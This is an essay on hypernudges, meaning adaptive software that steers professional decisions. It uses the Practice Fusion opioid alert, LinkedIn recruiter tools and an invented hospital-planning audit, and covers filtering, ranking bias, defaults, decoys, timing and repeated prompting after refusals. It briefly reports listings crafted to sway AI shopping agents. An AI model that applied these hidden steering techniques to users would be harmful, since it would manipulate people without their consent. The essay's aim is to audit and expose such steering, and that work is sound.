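# Hypernudges in decision support: when the presentation of options settles the choice

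## What a hypernudge is

A hypernudge is a way of steering people's choices with software that keeps adjusting what each person sees. The software selects, orders and describes the options, records how the person responds, and changes the next presentation accordingly. The person stays formally free to pick something else. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar then at King's College London, introduced the word in an article published online in May 2016, and her main examples were search engines, news feeds and navigation apps. Some software that helps professionals make decisions uses the same technique, and there a doctor or recruiter is responsible for a choice that the software has done much to shape.

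The simplest form of such steering is to add an option to a menu. From July 2016 to spring 2019, American doctors who kept patient records in software from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, saw a pop-up that asked about the patient's pain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), they then saw a drop-down list of treatments, ranging from a referral to a pain specialist to an opioid prescription, and a button that turned the selection into a treatment plan. Li and Zhou (2025) reconstruct the design from court papers in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. The list appeared if the patient had twice within four months reported a pain score of four or higher, or if the doctor diagnosed chronic pain after a short questionnaire. The alert went off about 230 million times,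 and Practice Fusion had put "Opioid Therapy" on the list whatever the patient's condition, next to options it took from a medical journal article.

The doctors did not know who had paid for the list. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion admitted that it solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid company to create the alert, and that the opioid company's marketing department financed it and helped design it. (The government's claims about thirteen similar deals with drug companies remain allegations.) Li and Zhou, who identify the company as Purdue Pharma, compared 5,401 physicians who had adopted the software with physicians of the same specialties, in the same areas, who used other products. While the alert was running, the Practice Fusion users filed 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than the comparison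 group, or about 0.8 extra claims per physician per year, even though the alert did not take away any of their options. Their claims for short-acting opioids, which the alert did not promote, did not rise.

### The basic terms

A *decision support system* is software that supplies information, options or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. In medicine, such systems also warn of drug interactions and wrong doses, and have a good record of reducing medication errors. *Choice architecture* is the way options are selected, ordered, described and timed for the person who chooses. It is unavoidable because every list has an order and a cut-off, so the useful question is who set it and for what purpose. The *choice architect* is whoever designs the choice architecture, or the organisation whose aims it serves. In the Practice Fusion case, a software vendor built a menu that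 served the aims of a drug company's marketing department, and the doctor using it had no way to tell.

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a *nudge* as any aspect of choice architecture that changes behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. They added that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. The definition does not require the choice architect to have good intentions. Placing fruit in front of the chocolate cake in a cafeteria is a nudge, unlike taxing the cake. The pain alert fits the definition fairly well, because the doctor could still choose other treatments from the same menu, and the sponsor paid the vendor, which left the doctor's own incentives unchanged.

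The best-known nudge is the *default*, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Far more people become registered organ donors when a driving-licence procedure registers them unless they object. The pain alert had no default, since a doctor had to click before any treatment plan appeared, but it steered doctors through the options it put on the menu.

A system's *lean* is the option it favours in its presentation or advice; the pain alert leaned toward long-acting opioids. A *nominal choice* is one in which the person may formally pick another option but the presentation almost always settles the outcome. An average of 0.8 extra claims a year is not enough to tell which prescriptions the menu decided, or to call these doctors' choices nominal in general. Steering can still be real, profitable and harmful when the presentation settles far fewer choices.

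*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available signs that it is wrong. It is a tendency in the person using the system, whereas a nudge is part of how the screen presents the options. A doctor who knows that a patient's pain is mild, but prescribes an opioid because the software lists it, shows automation bias. Not everyone has this tendency. Li and Zhou also cite research in which physicians distrust algorithmic advice, and in which radiologists give it too little weight against their own reading of a scan. Software can also steer a decision without automation bias. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026) describes automation bias in targeting as a commander seeing several plausible targets and giving too much weight to the one the system recommends. It distinguishes this from cases in which some options never appear. A sceptical commander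 can correct for an overrated recommendation, but doubting the listed options does little to recover one that the system left out.

### Yeung's control loop

In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2017) drew on theories of regulation, which often describe it as a control system with three parts: gathering information about behaviour, setting a standard, and changing behaviour that departs from it. A thermostat does the same with its thermometer, set temperature and switch. Physical design can also regulate behaviour, as when an ignition lock stops a car from starting until everyone has fastened a seat belt. Yeung argued that the analysis of large data sets had become another form of design-based regulation, and that it worked by nudging.

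Yeung distinguishes two uses of data in decisions. In automated decision-making, a system makes the decision itself and needs only people's data. Her examples range from ticket machines to an online payday lender. In decision guidance, the subject of her article, the person decides, but the software offers suggestions that prompt the choices its designer prefers. Her clearest example is a search engine, which returns hundreds of thousands of pages in ranked order, with paid listings on top. Searchers are free to read them all but seldom go beyond the first page or two, so whoever controls the ranking determines most of what they find.

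To explain what data add to an ordinary nudge, Yeung compared a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither compels the driver, who can accept the jolt and take the hump at full speed, or ignore a suggested turn. But the hump applies one fixed standard to everyone, so it slows ambulances as well as speeding cars. Google Maps tracks the vehicle's position and the traffic, works out the best current route, and issues the next instruction. If the driver misses a turn, the software uses that information to calculate a new route from the car's current position. Yeung called such guidance "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent" because all three parts of the control system run continuously, and each pass can revise the standard as well as the instruction.

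The loop reconfigures choices in three directions. It refines a person's options as their behaviour and surroundings change. It sends data back to the choice architect, who can store them and put them to other uses. It also adjusts what each person sees to match trends across all users, so one person's behaviour can change another's options within hours. One change to a platform's ranking reaches millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects only a car or two at a time.

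Google Maps is a mild example because the driver picks the destination and the software only picks the route. The stakes are higher when the choice architect also picks the destination, as in Yeung's example of Facebook's news feed. By the figures she cites, an average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, and an algorithm adapted to past clicks decided which posts came first. Facebook benefited from keeping users on the site, where they saw advertising. Yeung argues that this kind of steering can amount to deception, and that a user's click on the terms of service does not excuse it.

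### Mills's redefinition

Yeung described hypernudges at length without quite saying how they differ from nudges. Stuart Mills, a behavioural economist at the University of Leeds, took up that question in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (2022). He objected that personalisation, the obvious apparent difference, is not new. Nudge theorists had long worried that one nudge applied to a varied population helps some people and hurts others, which Sunstein called the problem of heterogeneity. Fitting nudges to individuals is the natural answer, and it doesn't require a large data set or a learning algorithm.

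Mills's evidence is an experiment reported in *Customized Nudging to Improve FAFSA Completion and Income Verification*. Page, Castleman and Meyer (2019) tested personalised text message reminders about the form that American students must file to get financial aid for college. As Mills describes it, students who had not started the form got a message to begin, those who had started got a message to finish, and those who had finished got a reminder to have their supporting documents ready. The experiment used only a messaging system that school districts already owned and a short script that read the status of each application. Mills concludes that these messages are personalised nudges and not a hypernudge.

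Mills distinguishes hypernudges by how they change, defining them as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". A hypernudge is therefore an arrangement of nudges, not a special type of nudge. A speed hump no longer affects a driver who has crossed it, whereas Google Maps keeps giving new instructions to a driver who ignores it, until he follows one or switches the software off. Mills argues that this arrangement puts three burdens on the chooser, those of avoiding the steering, understanding it and serving as its test subject.

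Mills's short definition does not quite exclude the text-message reminders he uses it to exclude, because they also changed over time in response to what each student had done. His fuller comparison does exclude them. In it, traditional nudges change periodically, while hypernudges change as fast as they can, draw on many streams of data and use sophisticated methods such as machine learning to predict what will work. The reminders went out at set intervals and depended on a single fact about each student. The difference between traditional nudges and hypernudges is therefore one of degree. One could try to sharpen it by asking whether the system learns which nudges work on whom. The reminder script did not, since its rule for matching messages to students never changed. But that test would make it doubtful that Google Maps counts as a hypernudge, because rerouting a car requires its position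 and the traffic, not a model of what persuades the driver. It seems better to ask what a system responds to, how quickly, and whether its rule for choosing the next presentation changes with experience.

*NudgeRank* (2024) describes a health recommender that meets every criterion for a hypernudge. The system sends people messages about exercise and similar habits. It keeps a network of data on its users, updates it as they act and as they open or ignore messages, and uses it to select later messages. New users get messages that other people in their demographic group have opened. The system clearly uses two of Yeung's three directions, the individual's own record and the trend in the population.

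Most nudging on screens is less elaborate than hypernudging. The survey *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) sorts 87 mechanisms by which an interface can affect choices. It also discusses combining them, as when a recommender truthfully ranks dishes by the user's past tastes and then highlights a healthier one further down. Mills treats hypernudging as part of this field of digital nudging, and it differs from the rest of the field by arranging many nudges over time.

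Hypernudges are also described by three features: dynamism, predictive capacity and hiddenness. Mills credits this list to Lanzing, who distilled it from Yeung's account in 2019 when writing about self-tracking devices. Mills splits dynamism into personalisation and real-time reconfiguration, ties prediction to the supply of feedback, and gives hiddenness little weight. Several experiments had found that ordinary nudges still work after people learn of them, but in 2022 Mills knew of no study that had tested this with a hypernudge. He also doubts that Yeung's starting example, the speed hump, is a nudge. She quoted Thaler and Sunstein's definition without the sentence that requires a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid, and a speed hump that can damage a car arguably fails that requirement. The objection does not affect the contrast between a fixed standard and a moving one.

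### Fixed and adaptive steering in professional work

The same distinction applies to decision support. Steering is *fixed* when it stays the same however the person responds, and *adaptive* when the person's responses change it. The pain alert was fixed. It used personal data, but these were the patient's pain scores, which determined when the menu appeared. A doctor's habit of declining opioids did not change what the menu offered.

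Recruitment software shows the adaptive kind in professional hands. Geyik, Dialani and colleagues (2018), in *In-Session Personalization for Talent Search*, describe a system that LinkedIn built for recruiters and deployed online. Earlier software had returned a static list, which stood until the recruiter rewrote the search. In the new design the recruiter could enter as little as a job title, say "software engineer". The system showed one candidate, the recruiter rated that candidate as a good or a bad fit, and the system reordered everyone not yet shown. In symbols, the list at step *t* is

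S′(t) = P( S′(t−1), q(t−1) )

where S′(t−1) is the previous ordering, q(t−1) is the recruiter's last rating (1 for a good fit, 0 for a bad one) and P is the rule for reordering. To make this work, the developers first sorted the candidates for each job title into overlapping groups by skills and seniority; for software engineers the groups included front-end and Android developers. The system then treated each group like a slot machine with an unknown payout. It drew candidates from several groups, watched which ones earned good ratings, and drew more from those. If a recruiter turned down two front-end developers and approved an Android developer, more Android developers would tend to follow.

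This system has every part of Yeung's loop. It monitors the recruiter through ratings, its standard is an estimate of what the recruiter wants, and it attempts to influence the recruiter through the next candidate it shows. Geyik and colleagues score an ordering by adding up a gain for each candidate the recruiter likes, and the gain shrinks with position, from 1 for a liked candidate in first place to 0.5 for one in third. The system therefore scores well when the recruiter likes many candidates and they appear near the top. The score does not measure whether the person hired turns out to be good at the job. The system also shows some candidates partly to learn from the recruiter's reaction to them.

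A loop like this learns from choices that it has arranged. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that a missing application can mean that the job seeker did not want the job, did not suit it, or never saw it. Recruiters' ratings are ambiguous in a similar way. If the system stops showing a type of candidate after two early rejections, that type receives no further ratings, and the absence of approvals can look like a settled preference.

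More recent designs extend the loop over weeks. Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure Inference as Memory*, also at LinkedIn, tested hiring assistants that remember earlier sessions and infer which of a recruiter's requirements are firm. If a recruiter says that location matters and then accepts someone in the wrong city, the assistant may mark location as flexible and search accordingly. The best version needed up to 39% fewer conversational turns than an assistant without memory. A harder task was to identify which requirement a recruiter had relaxed after a candidate turned down an approach. One version did this correctly in 60% of the cases where the evidence allowed an answer. Because the recruiters were simulated, the study measures how well an assistant can infer preferences but doesn't show how much it would shape a real recruiter's preferences. Bodigutla and colleagues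 note that a wrong inference can persist and influence later sessions.

Yeung's account needs care when applied to professional decision support, because she wrote mainly about consumers. Her one brief professional example is predictive policing, in which software ranks people or places for officials to inspect. A consumer is usually the person steered, the person whose data the system uses and the person who bears the result. When professionals use decision support, these roles are split between people. The system steers a doctor's choice of drug or a recruiter's choice of whom to interview, but the patient or applicant bears the result. The professional may agree to the steering, or even enjoy it, but that agreement does nothing for the patient or applicant.

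Professionals may also fail to notice how much software has done before they choose. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. Nearly all said that they alone made the decisions, but many also described using AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise the interviews they then judged. One senior recruiter said she could almost blindly send the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved on to interview, and still felt in control because she was the one responsible. Surati and colleagues call the software an "invisible architect". Their interviews cannot show how many hiring decisions would have been different without it, but they do show that a professional's sense of being in charge is weak evidence that the software made no difference.

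Many experiments are limited to testing a single fixed lean, where one group sees a recommendation for option A and another sees a recommendation for option B. This gives a clean measure, the *flip effect*, which is the difference between the two groups in the probability of choosing A. If 70% choose A when the system leans toward A, and 40% choose A when it leans toward B, the flip effect is 30 percentage points. The *follow rate*, the share of decisions in which people choose the option the system leans toward, is easier to collect from a working system but much harder to interpret. An adaptive system that perfectly predicted what a recruiter would have chosen anyway, and recommended it, would have a follow rate of 100% without influencing the recruiter's choices.

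A fixed lean is one component of a hypernudge, and its measured effect doesn't directly predict the effect of the whole. Adaptation could strengthen the steering, since the system can try again with a different presentation. It could also bring the lean closer to what the person already wanted, or give a watchful professional more chances to notice the pattern and resist it. Repetition matters even when the system never adapts. Li and Zhou found that in the three years after Practice Fusion withdrew its alert, the affected physicians still filed 11.6% more claims for long-acting opioids than the comparison group. The difference held among those who had moved to new locations or employers and were seeing new patients. The menu had stayed the same throughout, but the doctors' prescribing habits had changed. An experiment that records one choice per person would miss both that change and anything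 an adaptive system learned between choices.

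## Tracing how options are selected, ordered and described

To find out how far software settled a choice, an auditor has to start with what the software did before the person saw any options. The auditor takes one decision and follows its options through seven stages: which ones the software generated, which it filtered out, how it ranked the rest, which it made the default or highlighted, how it described each, when it showed them, and what it did after a refusal. At each stage, the auditor records the options that went in, the options that came out, the rule the software applied and who set that rule. The auditor can then rerun the stage with one thing changed and see whether the result changes. Interviewing the decision-maker can't replace this work, because she saw only what the software displayed.

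Consider an invented example. A hospital has to empty a block of wards for six weeks of repairs, and its operations manager must choose where the patients go. Planning software finds 40 feasible plans and shows her three. She cares most about keeping patients out of other hospitals and would pay £30,000 to avoid one transfer. Her own score for a plan would therefore be its price plus £30,000 per transfer, and the lowest score would win. The software counts only £5,000 per transfer. It also takes £300,000 off the score of any plan that books beds through a service its vendor owns, as plans A and C do. Five of the 40 plans look like this, with money in millions of pounds:

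| Plan | Price | Patients transferred | Software's score | Manager's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 45 | 1.43 | 2.85 | Shown first |
| B | 1.2 | 60 | 1.50 | 3.00 | Shown second |
| C | 1.6 | 50 | 1.55 | 3.10 | Shown third |
| D | 1.9 | 30 | 2.05 | 2.80 | Ranked too low to appear |
| E | 2.1 | 12 | none | 2.46 | Filtered out before scoring |

### Generation and filtering

A plan is "feasible" if it meets constraints that someone wrote down. If the vendor's constraints require the repairs to cover the whole block at once, none of the 40 plans will repair one half at a time, even if that would need hardly any transfers. The auditor needs the constraints, the input data and the software version, and can loosen the constraints one by one to see what new plans appear. A constraint is suspicious if it rules out an option that hospital planners consider ordinary and nobody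 at the hospital asked for it. An option can also be present for a bad reason. In Practice Fusion's pain alert, "Opioid Therapy" came from a different source than the options beside it, and an auditor could have seen that in a log of where each option came from.

Outsiders can also influence the list when an AI agent gathers the options. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested six language models on choices among three products. A nudge in a product's favour raised its probability of selection by 5 to 25 percentage points, although the effect wasn't statistically significant for two of the models. Listing a product first tended to lower its probability of selection, by 16 to 37 points, so an auditor can't assume that models favour the first option as people do.

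Sellers' listings seem to be changing accordingly. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They measured how much the text of a listing improved a language model's prediction of whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, that improvement grew by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change. Listings therefore came to carry more information about what an agent would do, but the result doesn't show that agents selected more products or that sellers acted on purpose. An auditor still needs copies of the documents the agent read, because a bias can come from them rather than from the system's code.

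A filter then removes some plans before the software ranks the rest. In the example, it drops every plan above £2 million, a limit left over from an earlier customer. The ten plans that the manager would have ranked highest each transfer 16 patients or fewer, but they need temporary wards, which bring the cost of each to between £2.1 million and £2.3 million, so the filter removes them all. Plans that do better by her standard tend to be more expensive, so the price limit in effect excludes the plans she values most. However carefully she compares the three displayed plans, she cannot choose any of those ten.

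A missing favourite doesn't prove steering, since any shortlist leaves out most options. If the software drew three of the 40 plans at random, it would miss all ten of her favourites with probability (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 41%. The probability of this happening by chance in each of five separate decisions of this kind is only about 1%. The auditor therefore needs a log, covering many decisions, of the rejected options and the rule that removed each one. The auditor should also move each threshold a little, since raising the price limit by 15%, to £2.3 million, brings back all ten plans. To learn what the manager would have preferred, the auditor can ask her to write down her criteria before she opens the software, or show her some rejected plans mixed in with the displayed ones, without labels.

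*Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* classifies showing only a subset of options as a "hiding" nudge, but adds that filtering options out entirely conflicts with the requirement that a nudge preserve freedom of choice. It therefore matters whether the screen has a button that opens the other 37 plans, and the log should record whether anyone presses it.

### Ranking

The software scores the surviving plans and sorts them by score. An auditor who has the formula can delete one term at a time to see whether the order changes. Without the £300,000 bonus for the vendor's booking service, Plan A's score worsens from 1.43 to 1.73 and Plan B moves into first place. If a term changes which plan comes first and serves none of the hospital's aims, the ranking is steering the choice toward someone else's interests.

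Order matters because people tend to inspect the top of a list first. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used data from an experiment at the travel site Expedia in which about a third of searches returned hotels in random order. After adjustment for price, star rating and similar features, people clicked on hotels in the top five places about 6 percentage points more often than on hotels in place 21 or below. Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its place did not affect whether they booked it, so the order worked by influencing which hotels people looked at.

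In searches that used Expedia's own ranking, position appeared to affect bookings as well, because the more suitable hotels were already near the top. Estimates from ordinary usage logs therefore overstate the effect of position. An auditor needs some random variation in the order and a record of which options each person opened. The size of Ursu's effect may not carry over to the hospital, because the data left out searches without a click and three plans take less effort to inspect than thirty hotels.

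The simplest such variation is to swap first and second place. Suppose 100 managers use the same screen and choose purely by position, with 70% taking the first plan, 20% the second and 10% the third. When A is first and B second, 70 managers choose A and 20 choose B. After the swap, 20 choose A and 70 choose B. A's share falls by 50 percentage points, which is the flip effect if order is the only part of the presentation that favors one plan. If half the managers choose by position and the other half would pick the same plan in either order, the swap moves A's share by 25 points. A swap can't show the filter's effect, because Plan E is absent from both orders.

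Real choices depend on both an option's position and its merit. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, describe an experiment with Google searches. When the more relevant of the top two results came first, users clicked it in 20 of 36 cases and the other result in 2. When the experimenters swapped the two, the first result still got more clicks, but by a much smaller margin: users clicked it in 12 of 36 cases and the more relevant result, now second, in 9.

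Radlinski and Joachims built an audit method that divides a list into neighbouring pairs and reverses each pair with 50% probability, so no result moves more than one place. It then compares how often people click each result in a pair when that result is the lower one. Shuffling the whole list would be more direct, but *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) warns that people may stop trusting an order that looks senseless, and then behave differently. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found that higher places in a shuffled list drew more clicks, but also that a place drew 29% more clicks on average when it held the most relevant item.

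### Defaults and highlighting

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed the default in its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Employees previously had to sign up. Under the new rule, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund. Participation was 86% among employees who joined in the first year of the new rule, compared with 49% among those who had joined the year before. The earlier group had also had longer to sign up, and only 37% of them had done so at the same length of service. Employees were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but the groups were broadly similar in age, pay and other respects.

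The default also influenced how much people saved. Of the automatically enrolled participants, 76% contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only 11% of participants in the earlier group had chosen at the same length of service. Many of these people would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea calculate that another 12% of the new employees were contributing 3% when they would probably have joined anyway and picked a different rate. They attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's advice.

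Because of that bunching, an auditor can look for an option that few people pick when they have to choose but most people keep when they don't have to. Suppose the hospital's software ticks Plan A in advance and confirms it at 5 p.m. if the manager does nothing. A log that reads "Plan A approved" would look the same whether she studied the plans for an hour or never opened the page. The log should also record what would have happened if she did nothing, whether she clicked, and when. A "recommended" badge is milder because she still has to act, but she may take either one as advice. Moving the tick or the badge to Plan B in comparable cases shows how much of Plan A's support came from it.

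### Descriptions and decoys

The software may hold thirty facts about each plan and display four. If the screen shows prices and bed numbers but leaves out transfers, the manager loses the fact she cares about most. If it shows a drawback of Plan B and none of Plan A, it favours A even though every sentence is true. Rewording an identical outcome can also change choices, which raises the separate question of whether she could judge rationally. The auditor should keep the exact text she saw, the source of each statement, and the facts that the system held but did not display. One omission may be an accident of layout, but omissions that repeatedly help the same option are harder to excuse.

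An explanation can influence a decision even without a recommendation. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, tested several forms of AI assistance on people predicting whether patients had diabetes. One form highlighted the facts that counted most in the AI's prediction but hid the prediction itself. The highlighting appeared to redirect the attention of intuitive decision-makers more than that of reflective ones. A list of "key considerations" beside the hospital plans could also redirect attention, so it belongs in the record even if it doesn't name a preferred plan.

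The other options on the screen also affect how good a plan looks. Plan C costs more than Plan A and transfers more patients, so A dominates it. Plan B does not dominate C, because B transfers even more patients. An option like C is a *decoy*. Hardly anyone chooses it, but it makes the option that dominates it look better. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, demonstrated the effect with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers and other products. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and its rival cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. Across the products, adding a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by an average of about 9 percentage points.

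The decoy effect is much smaller in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain and found a shift of roughly 1%, with far less among people who bought wine often. They had to infer which wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought that day. They also cite replication attempts in which decoys worked only when experimenters described the options' qualities in numbers. Decision support usually presents numbers, so the hospital screen is more like the laboratory than the shop, though an experienced manager may be more like the frequent wine buyer.

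An auditor can easily find a decoy, whatever its effect, by comparing every pair of displayed options on every attribute. Plan C takes up one of only three places even though Plan A is better on both attributes. Plan D, which none of the displayed plans dominates, could have been shown instead.

### Timing

A recommendation can arrive before or after the person has formed a view. Li and colleagues model the difference by treating a decision as a weighing of facts. Let *w* stand for the weights a person gives to the facts of a case when deciding alone. After an immediate recommendation the weights become

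w′ = w + s · c · δ

where *s* is +1 or −1 depending on which of two answers the software recommends, *c* is the software's stated confidence, and *δ* measures how far this person moves toward the advice. For someone who distrusts the software *δ* is negative, and the advice pushes the other way. If the person has to record a decision first, the model uses one value of *δ* when the software agrees with that decision and another when it contradicts it. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which this delay can reduce excessive reliance on AI, possibly at the cost of making people ignore good advice.

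Timing matters as well as sequence. Suppose the planning software finishes its calculations at 9 a.m., shows the three plans at 4.40 p.m. and confirms Plan A at 5 p.m. The manager has twenty minutes, which is enough to accept a plan but hardly enough to find out why there are only three. An auditor could detect this from four timestamps: when the options were ready, when they appeared, when the deadline fell and when the manager responded. A fifth should record when the manager noted her own view, if she did. A long delay may have an innocent cause, such as waiting for a colleague to check the data, so the auditor should also ask who or what released the results.

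### After a refusal

Suppose the manager turns down Plan A. In outline, an adaptive system chooses what to show her next with an algorithm like this:

1. Take the available data about the person and the case.
2. For each possible presentation, estimate the probability that this person will accept the favoured option.
3. Show the presentation with the highest estimate, or occasionally a different one in order to learn.
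4. Record the response, whether it is acceptance, refusal, delay or a click for more detail.
5. Update the estimates and, after a refusal, return to step 2.

Suppose the software can present its favoured plan with a deadline reminder or with a cost comparison. In past decisions, the manager accepted after 3 of 5 reminders (60%) and 5 of 9 cost comparisons (56%), so the software starts with the reminder. When she refuses, the reminder's acceptance rate falls to 3 of 6 (50%), and the software switches to the cost comparison. A rule that maximises acceptance can produce this sequence even if nobody at the vendor planned to wear her down.

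The driver Mills describes could end the prompts by switching off the navigation app, but a manager whose hospital requires the planning software can't easily stop using it. Each refusal takes her some effort, and accepting may be the only practical way to make the prompts stop.

Repetition can make a weak nudge strong. If each prompt succeeds 30% of the time, it fails 70% of the time. If the prompts are independent, all five of a series fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Independence here means that someone who has refused four times is as likely to accept the fifth prompt as a newcomer is to accept the first. That is seldom realistic. People differ in how persuadable they are, refusals can harden into annoyance, and an adaptive system may improve with practice. Each of the following invented patterns begins with the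 same 30%:

| Pattern of acceptance | After one prompt | After five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 30% chance each time, independently | 30% | 83% |
| Three people in ten always accept and the rest never do | 30% | 30% |
| Half the people have a 50% chance each time, half have 10% | 30% | 69% |
| The chance halves after every refusal | 30% | 48% |
| The chance rises by 5 points after every refusal | 30% | 92% |

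An auditor therefore can't predict the result of a series of prompts from the success rate of a single one. The auditor needs the acceptance rate at each step among people who refused every earlier prompt. The log should also contain the full sequence of presentations, the estimates behind them, and the rule for stopping. The stopping rule is particularly important because a system of this kind stops when the person accepts but can keep prompting after a refusal. If the software had to stop at the first refusal, the overall acceptance rate would stay at 30% under all five patterns.

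## Deciding whether the person was free to choose otherwise

Suppose the hospital's operations manager approves Plan A, and a patient's family later asks why the hospital moved 45 people when another plan would have moved 12. The vendor replies that the choice was hers. Whether that is true depends on four questions, which people often run together:

- Was another option formally available?
- Could she have found it and taken it at a reasonable cost?
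- Would she have chosen differently under another fair presentation?
- Whose aims did the presentation serve?

### Four questions about one approval

Plans B and C were on her screen, so she could have picked something else. If the screen also had a button that opened all 40 plans, including those the filter had removed, then Plan E was formally available too. Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge requires this kind of freedom, and an auditor can check for it by looking for the button.

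But if it takes two minutes to read a plan properly, reading the other 37 would have taken 74 minutes, and she had 20 before the software confirmed Plan A. She would also have needed a reason to press the button, and nothing on the screen suggested that it led to better plans. A reasonable amount of time and effort is roughly what a conscientious person in her job would spend on a decision of that size, which is more for emptying a block of wards than for ordering bed linen.

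We should ask what she would have chosen under a *fair* presentation, which shows the options that do best by her own criteria, gives the same facts about each, and orders or highlights them by a rule she would accept if she knew it. Many presentations can meet that standard. The presentation must be fair because a screen that swapped the prices of two plans could also change her choice, but that change would not be evidence about her freedom. Under a fair presentation she would very probably have rejected Plan A. Plan E costs £600,000 more but spares 33 patients a transfer. That is about £18,000 per transfer avoided, and she was willing to pay £30,000.

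The £300,000 bonus in the scoring formula furthered the vendor's aims, while the leftover £2 million price limit did not help anyone at the hospital achieve theirs.

The vendor's reply therefore rests on the one question that it can answer well.

### Deception and consent

Yeung objects to how nudges work, even when they leave every option open. She starts from the liberal view of an autonomous decision, in which a competent, informed person deliberates and can justify the result with her own reasons. Designers of many nudges try to bypass that deliberation by exploiting its known weaknesses. They control people without their consent, which on Yeung's account is what makes deception wrong. A nudge can deceive in this sense even if every statement on the screen is true.

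Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, gives an example of such a weakness. People buying a car readily add an expensive radio, but they would not spend that much on the same radio if the dealer could only offer it the next day. When somebody points out this inconsistency, they try to correct it, some by skipping the radio and others by deciding that it must be worth buying the next day too. Bovens infers that they had been acting on a rule they could not endorse.

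Companies usually answer that users agreed to the terms of service. Yeung replies that this agreement could at most waive users' right to privacy, and that to waive their separate right not to be deceived, they must consent specifically to the deceptive technique. Her example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether other people's emotions affected what those users posted. Facebook said the users had consented by accepting its terms. Yeung argues that they could not reasonably have expected the experiment, and that Facebook had probably not thought of it when it wrote the terms.

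To show what real consent might require, she imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance. It tells customers that many of them want to eat healthily but find it difficult, that the manager has therefore displayed the healthier food more prominently, and that this makes them more likely to choose it. Such a sign may remove the deception, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but it may also weaken the nudge.

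Vaguer notices do not achieve this. Yeung considers a social network that favours certain political candidates in its users' feeds. Telling users that the algorithm promotes the company's commercial success would not be enough, because it does not reveal the technique. Telling them that the feed favours the company's preferred candidates comes closer, and users who stayed might be giving *second-order consent*, which means agreeing in advance that someone may withhold information from them. But hardly anyone reads such notices. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year.

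The hospital manager is in a weaker position than the cafeteria's customers because she cannot do her planning elsewhere. Even if she received a perfect notice and consented, her consent would not cover the patients.

Disclosure can also make a nudge less effective. Bovens writes that the mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark", although later experiments have found ordinary nudges that still work when disclosed. He does not demand a sign beside every nudge, and it may be enough for him that anyone who pays attention could spot each one and recognise its purpose, even if few people do. A watchful cafeteria customer can see that the fruit is in front and work out why. By contrast, if a government announced that it would splice subliminal images into television programmes, viewers would still be unable to notice any particular image.

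By that standard, decision support can be worse than a cafeteria. A watchful manager can see that Plan A is at the top, but she can't see the £300,000 bonus. An adaptive system's influence is even harder to detect, because each person sees a different screen and has no common display to compare it with.

De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a person may find a nudge easy to resist even if they can't easily detect it. For example, someone who dislikes cake will walk past it wherever the cafeteria puts it. A person may also detect a nudge but be unable to resist it, as when a manager with 20 minutes to decide knows exactly what the software is doing but lacks the time to counter it.

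### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. To contrast it with persuasion and coercion, they describe a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that long summer evenings bring more customers, or offers overtime pay, she persuades them. If she credibly threatens to sack them, she coerces them, but they know what is happening and why they comply. If she makes the same threat without the authority to carry it out, she manipulates them, because they no longer understand their options.

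Besides creating false beliefs, a manipulator can exploit a person's guilt or her tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. On this account, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits such a vulnerability. Tailoring the nudge to the individual makes it more effective and more worrying, and Susser and colleagues give Yeung's hypernudges as an example.

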